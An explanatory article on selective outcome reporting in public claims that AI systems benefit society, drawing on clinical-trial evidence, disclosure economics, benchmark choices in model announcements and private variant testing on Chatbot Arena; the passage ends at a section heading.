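# Selective outcome reporting in claims that AI systems benefit society

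## What selective outcome reporting is

Selective outcome reporting means choosing which results to measure or publish based on how favourable they are or seem likely to be. The term comes from medicine, where researchers have compared clinical trial plans with the resulting articles and found results missing. It applies equally to public claims about the benefits of AI, since the organisation making the claim has often chosen the measurements too.

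Suppose a software company announces that "our assistant saves workers 40 minutes a day" because it asked several thousand users how much time they saved and the average answer was 40 minutes. In the same offices, it could also have measured the errors in the finished work, the time people spent checking what the assistant wrote, whether pay rose along with output, whether new staff still learned to do the task unaided, how much electricity the service used, and how many people the employer still had on the payroll a year later. Pay, skills, energy and jobs are separate outcomes from time saved, but checking and fixing errors directly reduce it. If users spend 25 minutes a day checking drafts and 10 more fixing mistakes they missed, and they left both out of their answers, the net saving is 5 minutes.

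### Terms

An *outcome* is a result that a study or evaluation could report, such as hours saved, exam marks or emissions. A *metric* is the way an evaluator measures an outcome. For example, an evaluator could measure time saved using the minutes that users report in a survey or timestamps from a work log. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of outcome. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of a single trial's data under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio, which is 1 when a treatment makes no difference, ranged from 0.23, a large effect, to 0.94, practically no effect.

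A *comparator* is what the evaluator compares the AI system with, such as the same work done without it or with last year's software. A *benefit claim* is a public statement that an AI system makes people or society better off. It may not include a number, as when a company promises to "give people their time back".

Such claims appear mainly in model cards, impact studies and productivity statements. A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, test results and limits; developers call the longer versions system cards. Many of the numbers in it are scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which measure ability and are only indirect evidence of benefit. Impact studies follow people who use a system, such as pupils, nurses or programmers. Some are *randomised trials*, which assign people or tasks by chance to use the system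 or go without. Productivity statements, such as the 40 minutes, are figures that companies give in press releases, customer stories and reports to investors.

Readers are more likely to notice an omission in an impact study than in a productivity statement. An impact study normally has a methods section, so readers can see when an outcome listed there is missing from the results. A productivity statement may consist of one number, with no account of what else the company asked.

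### Results withheld and results never sought

Selective outcome reporting takes two forms. In one, the organisation has the result and withholds it because of what it shows, as when the company also surveyed its users about errors, disliked the answer, and announced only the 40 minutes. This is close to the standard medical definition. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) defines outcome reporting bias as choosing which of a study's original outcomes to publish based on their results. Prieto and colleagues also include partial withholding, where a report mentions an outcome without enough data to interpret it, or shows a favourable time point and leaves out others. They use "outcome switching" for cases where the outcomes in the article differ from those in the registered plan. For example, a secondary outcome may have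 replaced the primary one, which is the main outcome the trial was designed to test.

In the other form, the organisation never measures the outcome, because the result might be unwelcome. Medical definitions mostly leave this out. Prieto and colleagues observe that commercial interests can influence the choice of outcomes and comparators before a trial begins, but they class this as a design bias. For AI, a wider definition that includes unmeasured outcomes is more useful. A drug company agrees its main measurements with a regulator, but an AI developer can usually design its own evaluation, and a definition that covered only measured outcomes would reward developers for deliberately not measuring those that might look bad.

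Selective reporting is harder to prove under the wider definition. A leak, a court order or an old protocol may reveal a withheld result, but if an organisation didn't measure an outcome because it expected a bad result, that expectation may have left no trace. An omission alone isn't proof, because every study leaves nearly everything unmeasured for lack of money and time. Proof requires showing that the organisation would have measured and published the outcome if the result had been, or had seemed likely to be, favourable. A single case can seldom show this, but a pattern across many reports can provide some evidence if the missing outcomes are mostly the kind that tend to come out badly.

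Selective outcome reporting does not require an intent to mislead. Suppose an analyst sees a disappointing result, decides the survey question was ambiguous, and drops the result. Even if the doubt is sincere, this is selective reporting unless the analyst would have had the same doubt about a favorable result. The definition also applies to AI's critics. A campaigner who measures both the electricity an AI assistant uses and the time it saves, but publishes only the electricity use, is reporting selectively.

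### Neighbouring practices

*Publication bias* occurs when whole studies go unpublished because of their results. If the company runs five pilots and publishes only the two that went well, both reports may still be complete. Dwan and colleagues distinguish this from outcome reporting bias, in which results are missing from studies that were published.

Selective outcome reporting partly overlaps with *p-hacking*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, and by convention researchers call a value below 0.05 statistically significant. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, define p-hacking broadly as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. The first of the 12 strategies they describe is to test several outcomes and report only those that reach significance, which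 is also selective outcome reporting. Other strategies, such as trying out different rules for discarding outliers, can be used with a single outcome. Selective outcome reporting can also happen without p-values, as when a company picks the best of six averages for a press release. Stefan and Schönbrodt also cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents admitted to reporting outcomes selectively. No other questionable practice in the survey had a higher rate of admission, and respondents also rated this one the most defensible, which fits the view that much of it happens in good faith.

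*Spin* is a matter of wording. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* gives the example of presenting a non-significant result as though it showed an effect. Usage varies, and *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, a guide for dental researchers, classes selective outcome reporting as spin. It is useful to separate the two because a careful reader can see a null result and reject an author's description of it as "a promising trend", but can't assess a result that was never reported.

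*Training to the test* means training a model on the problems later used to score it, or on near copies of them. This makes it hard to tell a gain in ability from memorisation, so a developer could publish every score it has and still mislead. To check for such reuse, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark problems, looking for shared passages and near duplicates.

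*Fabrication* means inventing data. A fabricated study can include every outcome a reader might want, and one of the hard cases below includes many of them.

### The evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers had long suspected that trialists reported their outcomes selectively, but until 2004 the direct evidence consisted of case reports. That year, *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, by Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, compared trial protocols, which set out in advance what a trial will measure, with every journal article from the same trials. The protocols came from the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Of 274 protocols for randomised trials, 102 had led to journal articles by 2003. These 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes, with a median of 27 per trial. Chan and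 colleagues counted an outcome as fully reported if the articles gave enough data for a meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several studies.

In the median trial, the articles gave incomplete data on 50% of efficacy outcomes (whether the treatment worked) and 65% of harm outcomes. Full reporting was also related to the results, which is the evidence of selection. Statistically significant outcomes had higher odds of being fully reported than non-significant ones, 2.4 times as high for efficacy (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0) and 4.7 times as high for harm (1.8 to 12.0). An odds ratio of 2.4 would arise, for example, if trialists fully reported 71% of their significant outcomes and 50% of the others. Only 50 of the trials could be used for the efficacy ratio and 18 for the harm ratio, because no ratio can be calculated for a trial that fully reported all of its outcomes or none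 of them. The ratios also varied widely from trial to trial.

Of the 82 trials in the study that defined a primary outcome, 51 (62%) changed, introduced or omitted at least one between protocol and article, and no article acknowledged the change. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14; in the other 21 the direction was mixed or unclear. The 62% therefore measures how often trials departed from their plans, and the odds ratios are better evidence of bias. Later studies have found similar departures, in 40% to 62% of trials in the review by Dwan and colleagues and in about a third in the broad assessments that Prieto and colleagues cite. Prieto and colleagues warn that a discrepancy does not by itself establish bias, since an investigator may have had a sound scientific reason for it.

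Chan and colleagues also asked the trialists whether their trials had unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, and the documents showed that all 42 were wrong. Trialists who later explained why they had omitted efficacy outcomes cited lack of statistical significance, lack of space and lack of clinical importance equally often. In a follow-up by Chan and Altman, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, trialists gave the same three reasons. Lack of space and lack of clinical importance sound innocent, but a researcher who has just seen a null result may find it easier to judge the outcome unimportant. The bias had no detectable link to who funded the trial, which is some evidence that it is not specific to companies.

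*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with an even better record, the reviews held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to market a drug, and must then report the results using the methods they specified beforehand. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching articles.

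| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who had read all the articles would have found 94% of the trials positive. By the agency's count, 51% were.

The unpublished trials are a case of publication bias. The 11 in the fourth column are selective outcome reporting in the strict sense: the planned primary outcome was non-significant, and the article presented a different, positive result as the main finding. Nine of the 11 articles omitted the planned outcome entirely. Together, the two biases raised the apparent effect of the drugs by 32%, from 0.31 to 0.41 standard deviations. Turner and colleagues found that every drug still beat placebo when they pooled the complete data, so selection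 exaggerated a real benefit. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the exaggeration was half as large for four newer antidepressants, 0.05 standard deviations compared with 0.10.

Both the Danish and the American study relied on a second record, made before the results were known and held by someone other than the investigators. Counting the outcomes missing from an AI company's productivity statement requires a similar record, but often only the statement is available.

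### Hard cases

Suppose the company publicly registers a plan to measure only minutes saved, and then publishes the result whatever it is. It has withheld nothing, but whether it has selected its outcome depends on why it planned to measure only one. It may have done so to save money. But if the company had already tried the assistant in its own offices, noticed the errors and deliberately left them out of the plan, then it avoided an unwelcome result by not measuring them, and the public plan makes the evaluation look more rigorous than it is. Prieto and colleagues make a similar point about trials, that registration makes later changes easier to spot but cannot remove a bias that was in the design from the start.

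Selective outcome reporting should be judged against everything an organisation has made public about an evaluation. Chan and colleagues searched all of a trial's articles before they called an outcome unreported. Advertisements rarely have room for more than one number, so an advertisement that gives a single true number is not necessarily selective. If the company's website has the full survey, including the results on errors, then the company has published its outcomes, and any complaint about the advertisement is about emphasis. If people outside the company will only ever see that one number, the advertisement is selective. The rule is harder to apply to a result deep in a technical appendix, which is public only in a rather formal sense.

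Some outcomes cannot be measured yet. If an assistant came out in March, nobody can say what five years of use will do to people's skills. Leaving that out is not selective, because the reason has nothing to do with how the result might look. Chan and colleagues accept that trialists may drop even a primary outcome if some obstacle prevents its measurement or new evidence discredits the measure. But this excuse is easy to abuse. A company might publish self-reported time savings but decline to publish self-reported loss of skill because self-reports are unreliable. Self-reported time savings are a weak measure too, so the company is applying its standard only to the unfavorable outcome. It could at least name that outcome and explain why there is no figure.

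The last case is a paper that nobody should rely on, even though it reported costs and losers in detail. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described the randomised introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in a large American firm's laboratory. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that efficiency rose by 13 to 15% after input costs. It also reported that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists while the bottom third gained very little, and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work. It would easily pass a check for selective outcome reporting. Within weeks it had reached a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar and testimony to Congress.

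In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has no confidence in "the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Dugan and Lahart's Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, reported that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study. Corning and 3M, two large materials companies, told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them. The number of research teams in the study had fallen from 421 to 221 between two drafts five months apart.

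The problem in this case was the data, and access to the raw files or a call to the firm would have exposed it. A required list of outcomes would not have. Unfavorable results in a report are some evidence against selective reporting, but they don't show that anyone collected the data. The findings that scientists were unhappy and gains were unequal may even have made the paper more believable. Dugan and Lahart remark that its findings resembled "the messiness of real life".

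### The argument in five premises

The charge that selective outcome reporting distorts the public case for AI comes down to five premises:

1. Developers hold, or could obtain, more results about the effects of their systems than they publish.
2. What they publish depends on how favourable it is.
3. Readers do not fully correct for this.
4. The missing outcomes could change the verdict on whether a system does good, and for whom.
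5. Available standards would expose those outcomes.

It is easy to believe that developers have unpublished results, and this is harmless in itself, since no organisation publishes everything. A claim of selective outcome reporting depends mostly on showing that favourable results are more likely to be published. Chan and Turner used protocols and regulators' files to show this in medicine, but the claim about AI needs its own evidence. Developers may publish whatever is easy to measure, such as benchmark scores or survey answers, and those results may merely happen to be favourable. The public record would then be just as lopsided, even though nobody had chosen what to publish based on the results.

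Readers might also correct for selective reporting themselves. If everyone assumed that unpublished figures were bad, companies with good figures on errors would publish them, and readers would rightly infer that the remaining companies had bad ones. This works only if readers know which outcomes a company could have published. The Danish trialists' denials suggest that asking is a poor way to find out, and Turner and colleagues concluded that even a diligent review of the antidepressant literature would have overstated how well the drugs worked.

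Missing outcomes change the verdict only if they are large enough. In the invented example, checking and repairs reduced the time saved from 40 minutes to 5. If they had taken only 3 minutes, the company would still have reported selectively, but it would have been right that its assistant saves people a useful amount of time. Similarly, the antidepressants did work, though less well than the journals implied. If the premise about standards is false, readers still have reason to distrust benefit claims, but making developers follow those standards would not give readers better claims.

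## How much selection can inflate a claim

How much selection inflates a claim depends on how many results an organisation can choose from and how widely those results vary. Results vary partly by chance and partly because a system helps more in some places, or on some outcomes, than on others. Larger samples reduce the inflation from chance but not the inflation from real differences.

### The best of many chance results

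Suppose a company tests its assistant in 20 offices, and the assistant saves nobody any time. In each office the company randomly assigns 200 people to use the assistant and 200 to work without it, then compares how long the two groups spend on paperwork each day. By chance, 5% of such comparisons are statistically significant, and half of those favour the assistant, so each office has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the assistant's favour. If the offices are independent, the chance that none of them has such a result is 0.975^20, or about 60%, which leaves the company about a 40% chance of at least one to put in a press release. For k independent outcomes, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975^k. At k = 27, the median number of outcomes in the Danish trials that Chan and colleagues examined, it would be about 50%, although outcomes within one trial are rarely independent.

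Press releases usually report the size of a benefit as well as its existence. The *standard error* of an estimate is how far it typically falls from the truth by chance. If people's daily paperwork time varies with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the difference between the averages of two groups of 200 has a standard error of 40 × √(2/200), or 4 minutes. Chance errors in averages like these are close to normally distributed, and the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 offices will therefore show an average saving of about 7.5 minutes a day even when the true saving is zero. If the assistant truly saves 5 minutes in every office, the best office will show about 12.5 on average, and a company that publishes only that office's figure will report about two and a half times the true benefit.

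Results from different offices may be nearly independent, but 20 metrics taken from the same people are correlated, because a group that happens to have a quiet month will look fast on most of them. If every pair of results has the same correlation r, each error is the sum of a part shared by all 20 results, with weight √r, and a separate part, with weight √(1 − r). The shared part raises or lowers every result together, so it doesn't affect which one looks best, and it averages to zero. Only the separate parts cause inflation, so the 1.87 must be multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5 this gives 1.32 standard errors, or 5.3 minutes, and the chance of at least one significant success falls from 40% to about 21%.

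| Outcomes to choose from | Chance of at least one significant success (independent) | Average inflation, independent | Average inflation, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 min | 0 min |
| 5 | 12% | 4.7 min | 3.3 min |
| 10 | 22% | 6.2 min | 4.4 min |
| 20 | 40% | 7.5 min | 5.3 min |
| 50 | 72% | 9.0 min | 6.4 min |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few outcomes. Choosing the best of five adds 4.7 minutes, while going from 20 outcomes to 50 adds only 1.5 minutes. An organisation can therefore mislead people without searching through many outcomes. The same arithmetic applies when a developer privately tests several variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes the best score.

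Selection can also inflate critics' claims. If the assistant truly saves people 5 minutes a day in every office, a campaigner who published only the worst result from the 20 offices would report, on average, that people lose 2.5 minutes a day by using it.

### Selection among accurate results

Quadrupling the number of people in each office would halve the standard error and every figure in the inflation columns. The inflation shrinks in proportion to the standard error only because the offices in the example had the same true saving. If the true saving instead varied between offices, with an average of 5 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, and the standard error were still 4, the observed results would have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 minutes. The best of 20 would then be, on average, 9.3 minutes above the company-wide average. Chance would account for 16/25 of that excess,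 about 6 minutes, which a second trial in the same office would not reproduce. The other 3.4 minutes would come from that office's higher true saving.

If the company could test an unlimited number of people, chance would not affect the results, but the best office's saving would still be 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 minutes above the average. The company would announce a saving of 10.6 minutes. That figure would be correct for that office and highly statistically significant, and repeating the trial there would confirm it, but it would be more than twice the saving that the average office could expect.

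Real differences between outcomes can be larger than differences between offices, and some outcomes get worse. In the earlier example, a company advertised 40 minutes saved and left out 35 minutes of checking and repairs. Surveying a million users would only have narrowed the margin of error around the 40. Readers can subtract one figure from the other because both are in minutes, but pay, skills and electricity have no common unit. When those are the missing outcomes, the inflation has no single size, and readers have to decide how much each outcome matters.

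### The unravelling argument

These calculations assume that readers take the published figure at face value. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave a reason to expect that they won't. He asked whether a law that forces sellers to disclose facts adds anything to a law against lying. In his example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number inside, or may say "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller's best policy is to state the true number.

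The same reasoning would apply to benefit claims. Suppose many companies sell assistants, each has measured the net time its product saves, and the savings are spread evenly between 0 and 40 minutes. If every company kept quiet, readers would assume each product saves the average, 20 minutes, and companies above 20 would gain by publishing. The remaining silent companies would then average 10 minutes, so those above 10 would publish too, and this would continue until only companies whose products save no time were silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman showed that even a monopolist with no repeat customers would disclose everything, so the argument doesn't fail just because there are few leading AI developers.

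Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom's two conditions for full disclosure were that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest, which is much closer to selective outcome reporting.

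Buyers can detect withholding only if they know that the seller has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a reader of a productivity statement usually doesn't know whether the company measured errors. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. When the seller learns that the product is poor, it keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell this silence from the silence that follows an inconclusive test, so some information always stays hidden.

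Suppose instead that only half of the companies in the example have measured their net saving, and readers know this proportion but not which companies have measured. Companies with results below 16.6 minutes will then stay silent, and readers who reason perfectly will credit every silent company with 16.6 minutes. The companies withholding results make up 41% of those that measured, and their true average is 8.3 minutes. Even if nine in ten companies had measured, those with results below 9.6 minutes would stay silent. In both cases, readers are right on average about silent companies as a group, but they credit the companies withholding low results with about twice their true average saving.

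The assumption that disclosure is free fits some AI claims better than others. Publishing one more number costs a company almost nothing, but Grossman's argument also requires that anyone can check the number easily. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which a buyer can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is hard to verify. Outsiders can check a benchmark score fairly easily if they can run the model. To check a claim about minutes saved, they would need work logs, which may contain customers' data, and an account of how the company chose its comparator. Even a modest cost of disclosure leaves some results hidden. In the example where every company has measured, if publishing a checkable figure cost a company as much as it would gain from being credited with 3 more minutes saved, every company with a saving below 6 minutes would keep quiet.

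### Whether readers are sceptical enough

The argument also assumes that readers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and those who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more. Their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they had repeated feedback.

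Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, built on this game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows or hides it. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. With full unravelling, senders would hide nothing except perhaps a 1. In the experiment they disclosed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. Those rates imply that nearly four-fifths of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s, yet receivers who saw nothing guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers.

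In another version, each sender had two numbers, so a receiver who saw only one might notice that the other was missing. This resembles a company that publishes time saved but leaves out errors. Senders expected a missing number to arouse suspicion, and they disclosed 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, but receivers were no more suspicious than before. This supports asking for several outcomes, since senders disclosed more bad news when they expected scrutiny. However, the effect may fade if senders learn that receivers don't react.

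Feedback may matter more. Farina and Leccese note that in several earlier experiments, including a version of the game by Jin and colleagues, hiding became less common as players learned the results of previous rounds. People who read benefit claims seldom get such feedback, because the withheld figure rarely comes out.

In these games senders could mislead only by hiding a number, but an AI company usually publishes something and benefits from choosing what. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied that choice with 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. Balls marked A make up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The reverse is true for balls marked D, and the shares of B and C fall in between. The sender sees the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and can show the receiver either one ball or up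 to three, depending on the group. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more the higher this estimate is, whatever the colour. The receiver always knows how many balls the sender had to choose from.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Receivers' average overestimate (percentage points) | Correlation between estimate and true colour |
|---|---|---|---|
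| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 0.15 |

When senders had no spare balls, they showed only about two-thirds of the balls they could. With 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed nearly as many as they were allowed to, and mostly picked the best. Receivers adjusted for this. When shown a single A, they put the chance that the urn was red at 82% if the sender had one ball, which is exactly right, and at 64% if the sender had 50. But a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so if every sender showed the best ball available, an A would be almost uninformative and the correct estimate would be about 50%. Some senders held back good balls when the urn was yellow, which made an A slightly more informative, but receivers still overestimated by about 10 points on average.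 These figures come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, and receivers had seen the answer after every round.

Students playing for about $30 may be less careful than a hospital buying software. But the receivers' task was easier in other ways, since real readers don't know how many results a company had, and nobody corrects them after each press release. Farina and colleagues found that receivers made errors of similar size about hidden and selected evidence, but selection distorted their estimates more because it was much more common. A rule that senders must show their full quota would therefore have changed little in the groups with 10 or 50 balls. Letting senders show three balls instead of one helped receivers a great deal when there were 10 to choose from, but not at all when there were 50.

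### When the best result is informative

Selection does not always destroy information. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with one who sees the best of several and knows how many there were. When the chance errors are normally distributed, the second evaluator makes better decisions, rejecting good treatments less often for the same rate of wrongly accepting poor ones.

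In the minutes example, the figure from a single random office has a standard error of 4 minutes. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest figure from 20 offices with the same true saving is 7.5 minutes too high on average, with a standard deviation of only about 2.1 minutes. A reader who knows that there were 20 offices can subtract 7.5 minutes and get an estimate almost twice as precise as the figure from the random office.

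Di Tillio and colleagues showed that whether selection harms the evaluator depends on the upper tail of the errors. If very large errors are more common, as in the exponential distribution, the best result varies more than a random one and selection does harm. The form of selection matters too. With normal errors, seeing only results that pass a fixed threshold is worse than seeing random ones, which is a reason to worry about companies that publish only what reaches significance. A scale with a ceiling causes a different problem. In the urn experiment, no ball is better than an A, so with enough draws almost every sender has one to show. The best of many ratings on a five-star scale would be useless for the same reason.

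To correct an AI benefit claim for selection, a reader must know how many results there were. If a reader sees 12.5 minutes and doesn't know whether the company tested one office or 50, the right correction could be anywhere from 0 to 9 minutes. The correction also assumes that all the results measure the same quantity. If a company picked the best of 20 different outcomes, a reader can infer little about how bad the other 19 were. Di Tillio and colleagues compare selected evidence with an equal amount of random evidence, not with everything the sender has. If the company published the results from all 20 offices, readers could average them and get a standard error of 0.9 minutes, less than half the uncertainty that remains after a perfect correction of the best result.

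## Which benchmarks developers choose to report

A developer chooses which benchmarks to run on a model and then which scores to announce, and it can favour good results at either step. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) think it unlikely that announcements reflect all of a developer's internal tests.

The developer also chooses the test settings, including the prompt and the software around the model, and these can change the score. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that prompting the company's GPT-5 model to check its work and formatting before submitting it raised the model's win rate in comparisons by 5 percentage points. In *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the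 projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop computer. They put the higher figure in their main results, explained why, and gave both in an appendix.

Developers also choose which rival models to include in the comparison, and a new model looks better next to last year's competitors than next to this month's. Finally, claiming a benefit from the score requires arguing that a model which does well on the test will make people more productive or better off. Readers can examine that argument, but they usually can't see the earlier choices.

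### What announcements highlight

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks in 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The other 57 single-developer benchmarks appeared in two or more releases, so readers could compare that developer's new model with its older ones, but not with other developers' models. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

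The variety of reported benchmarks makes it hard to compare models, but it does not by itself prove that developers chose benchmarks by their results. Some of the models generate video or audio and need different tests from a model that writes code. A benchmark that came out in November had little time to appear in a second model release. Developers may also report different benchmarks because they sell to different customers. To show selection, a researcher would need scores on the benchmarks that each developer left out, which the dataset does not include. It would be good evidence of selection if models usually led their rivals on the reported benchmarks and trailed on the omitted ones.

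The study also covers only press releases and company blog posts, not model cards. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for social bias or resistance to attack, but Baack and colleagues note that developers usually put such results in model cards. A score missing from an announcement may therefore be public elsewhere.

Two of their other findings, on how benchmarks are labelled and who creates them, bear more directly on how developers use benchmarks to promote their models. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This is closer to spin than to selective reporting, because the score is still reported. Also, 36 of the benchmarks were created wholly or partly by a developer that then used them to evaluate its own models.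 A developer that writes the test can choose tasks that suit its model, although its model doesn't always score highest, as GDPval shows.

### Whether anyone else has checked

Readers could catch some selective reporting by comparing developers' scores with those of outside testers, but they seldom have results from two parties to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was not necessarily the developer, because much of the data comes from public leaderboards and testing tools.

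Results reported only by developers were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), which test whether a model can carry out multi-step tasks, and on general benchmarks (12.5%), but were rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agentic benchmarks most resemble paid work, so outside checks are scarcest where they would help most in judging claims about productivity.

Reuel and colleagues also checked whether the published details were enough to repeat a test. They looked for basic settings, such as the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answer is. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of results. In the 180 pairings reported by both the developer and an outsider, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied 0.0%. The sample is small, and the database may be missing settings that developers mentioned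 in footnotes.

Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The choice of settings and tester therefore often changes the score noticeably. The count includes differences in either direction, so it isn't evidence that developers inflate their own scores.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among results comes from the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

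*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers were testing several unreleased variants of a model at once, under false names, and did not have to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer that tests this way can publish its best score and withhold the rest, and the published score will be too high on average for the reasons given in the previous section. Singh and colleagues could not see how Meta's variants had scored, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to do this but could not show how much it gained.

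*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses simulations to estimate the possible gain, but its figures are inconsistent. The main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points for only 10. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators object that the original chart depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. Against an equally good model, a gain of 11 points would raise the expected share of wins from 50% to just under 52%, and a gain of 50 points would raise it to 57%.

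Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that a gap of that size is within the expected statistical noise, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores exploits that noise. The margins of error in this test suggest a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the best of 27 identical variants would score roughly 20 points too high.

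LMArena's better argument is that votes cast after release gradually correct a lucky score, but those votes don't remove a real difference between variants. In a second test, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may have been real. LMArena sees testing variants as a service that helps developers find the model people like best. This service misleads people only if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one they can get, as happened with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version Meta had released to the public.

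Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and LMArena's business depends on its reputation. LMArena also denied favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena's April 2026 rules include neither measure. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they like. The rules do require Arena to mark the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In its reply, LMArena had proposed such a label only for developers that tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This should reduce the effect of luck on scores,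 but readers still don't learn how many variants a developer tried.

### GDPval and the hundredfold speed-up

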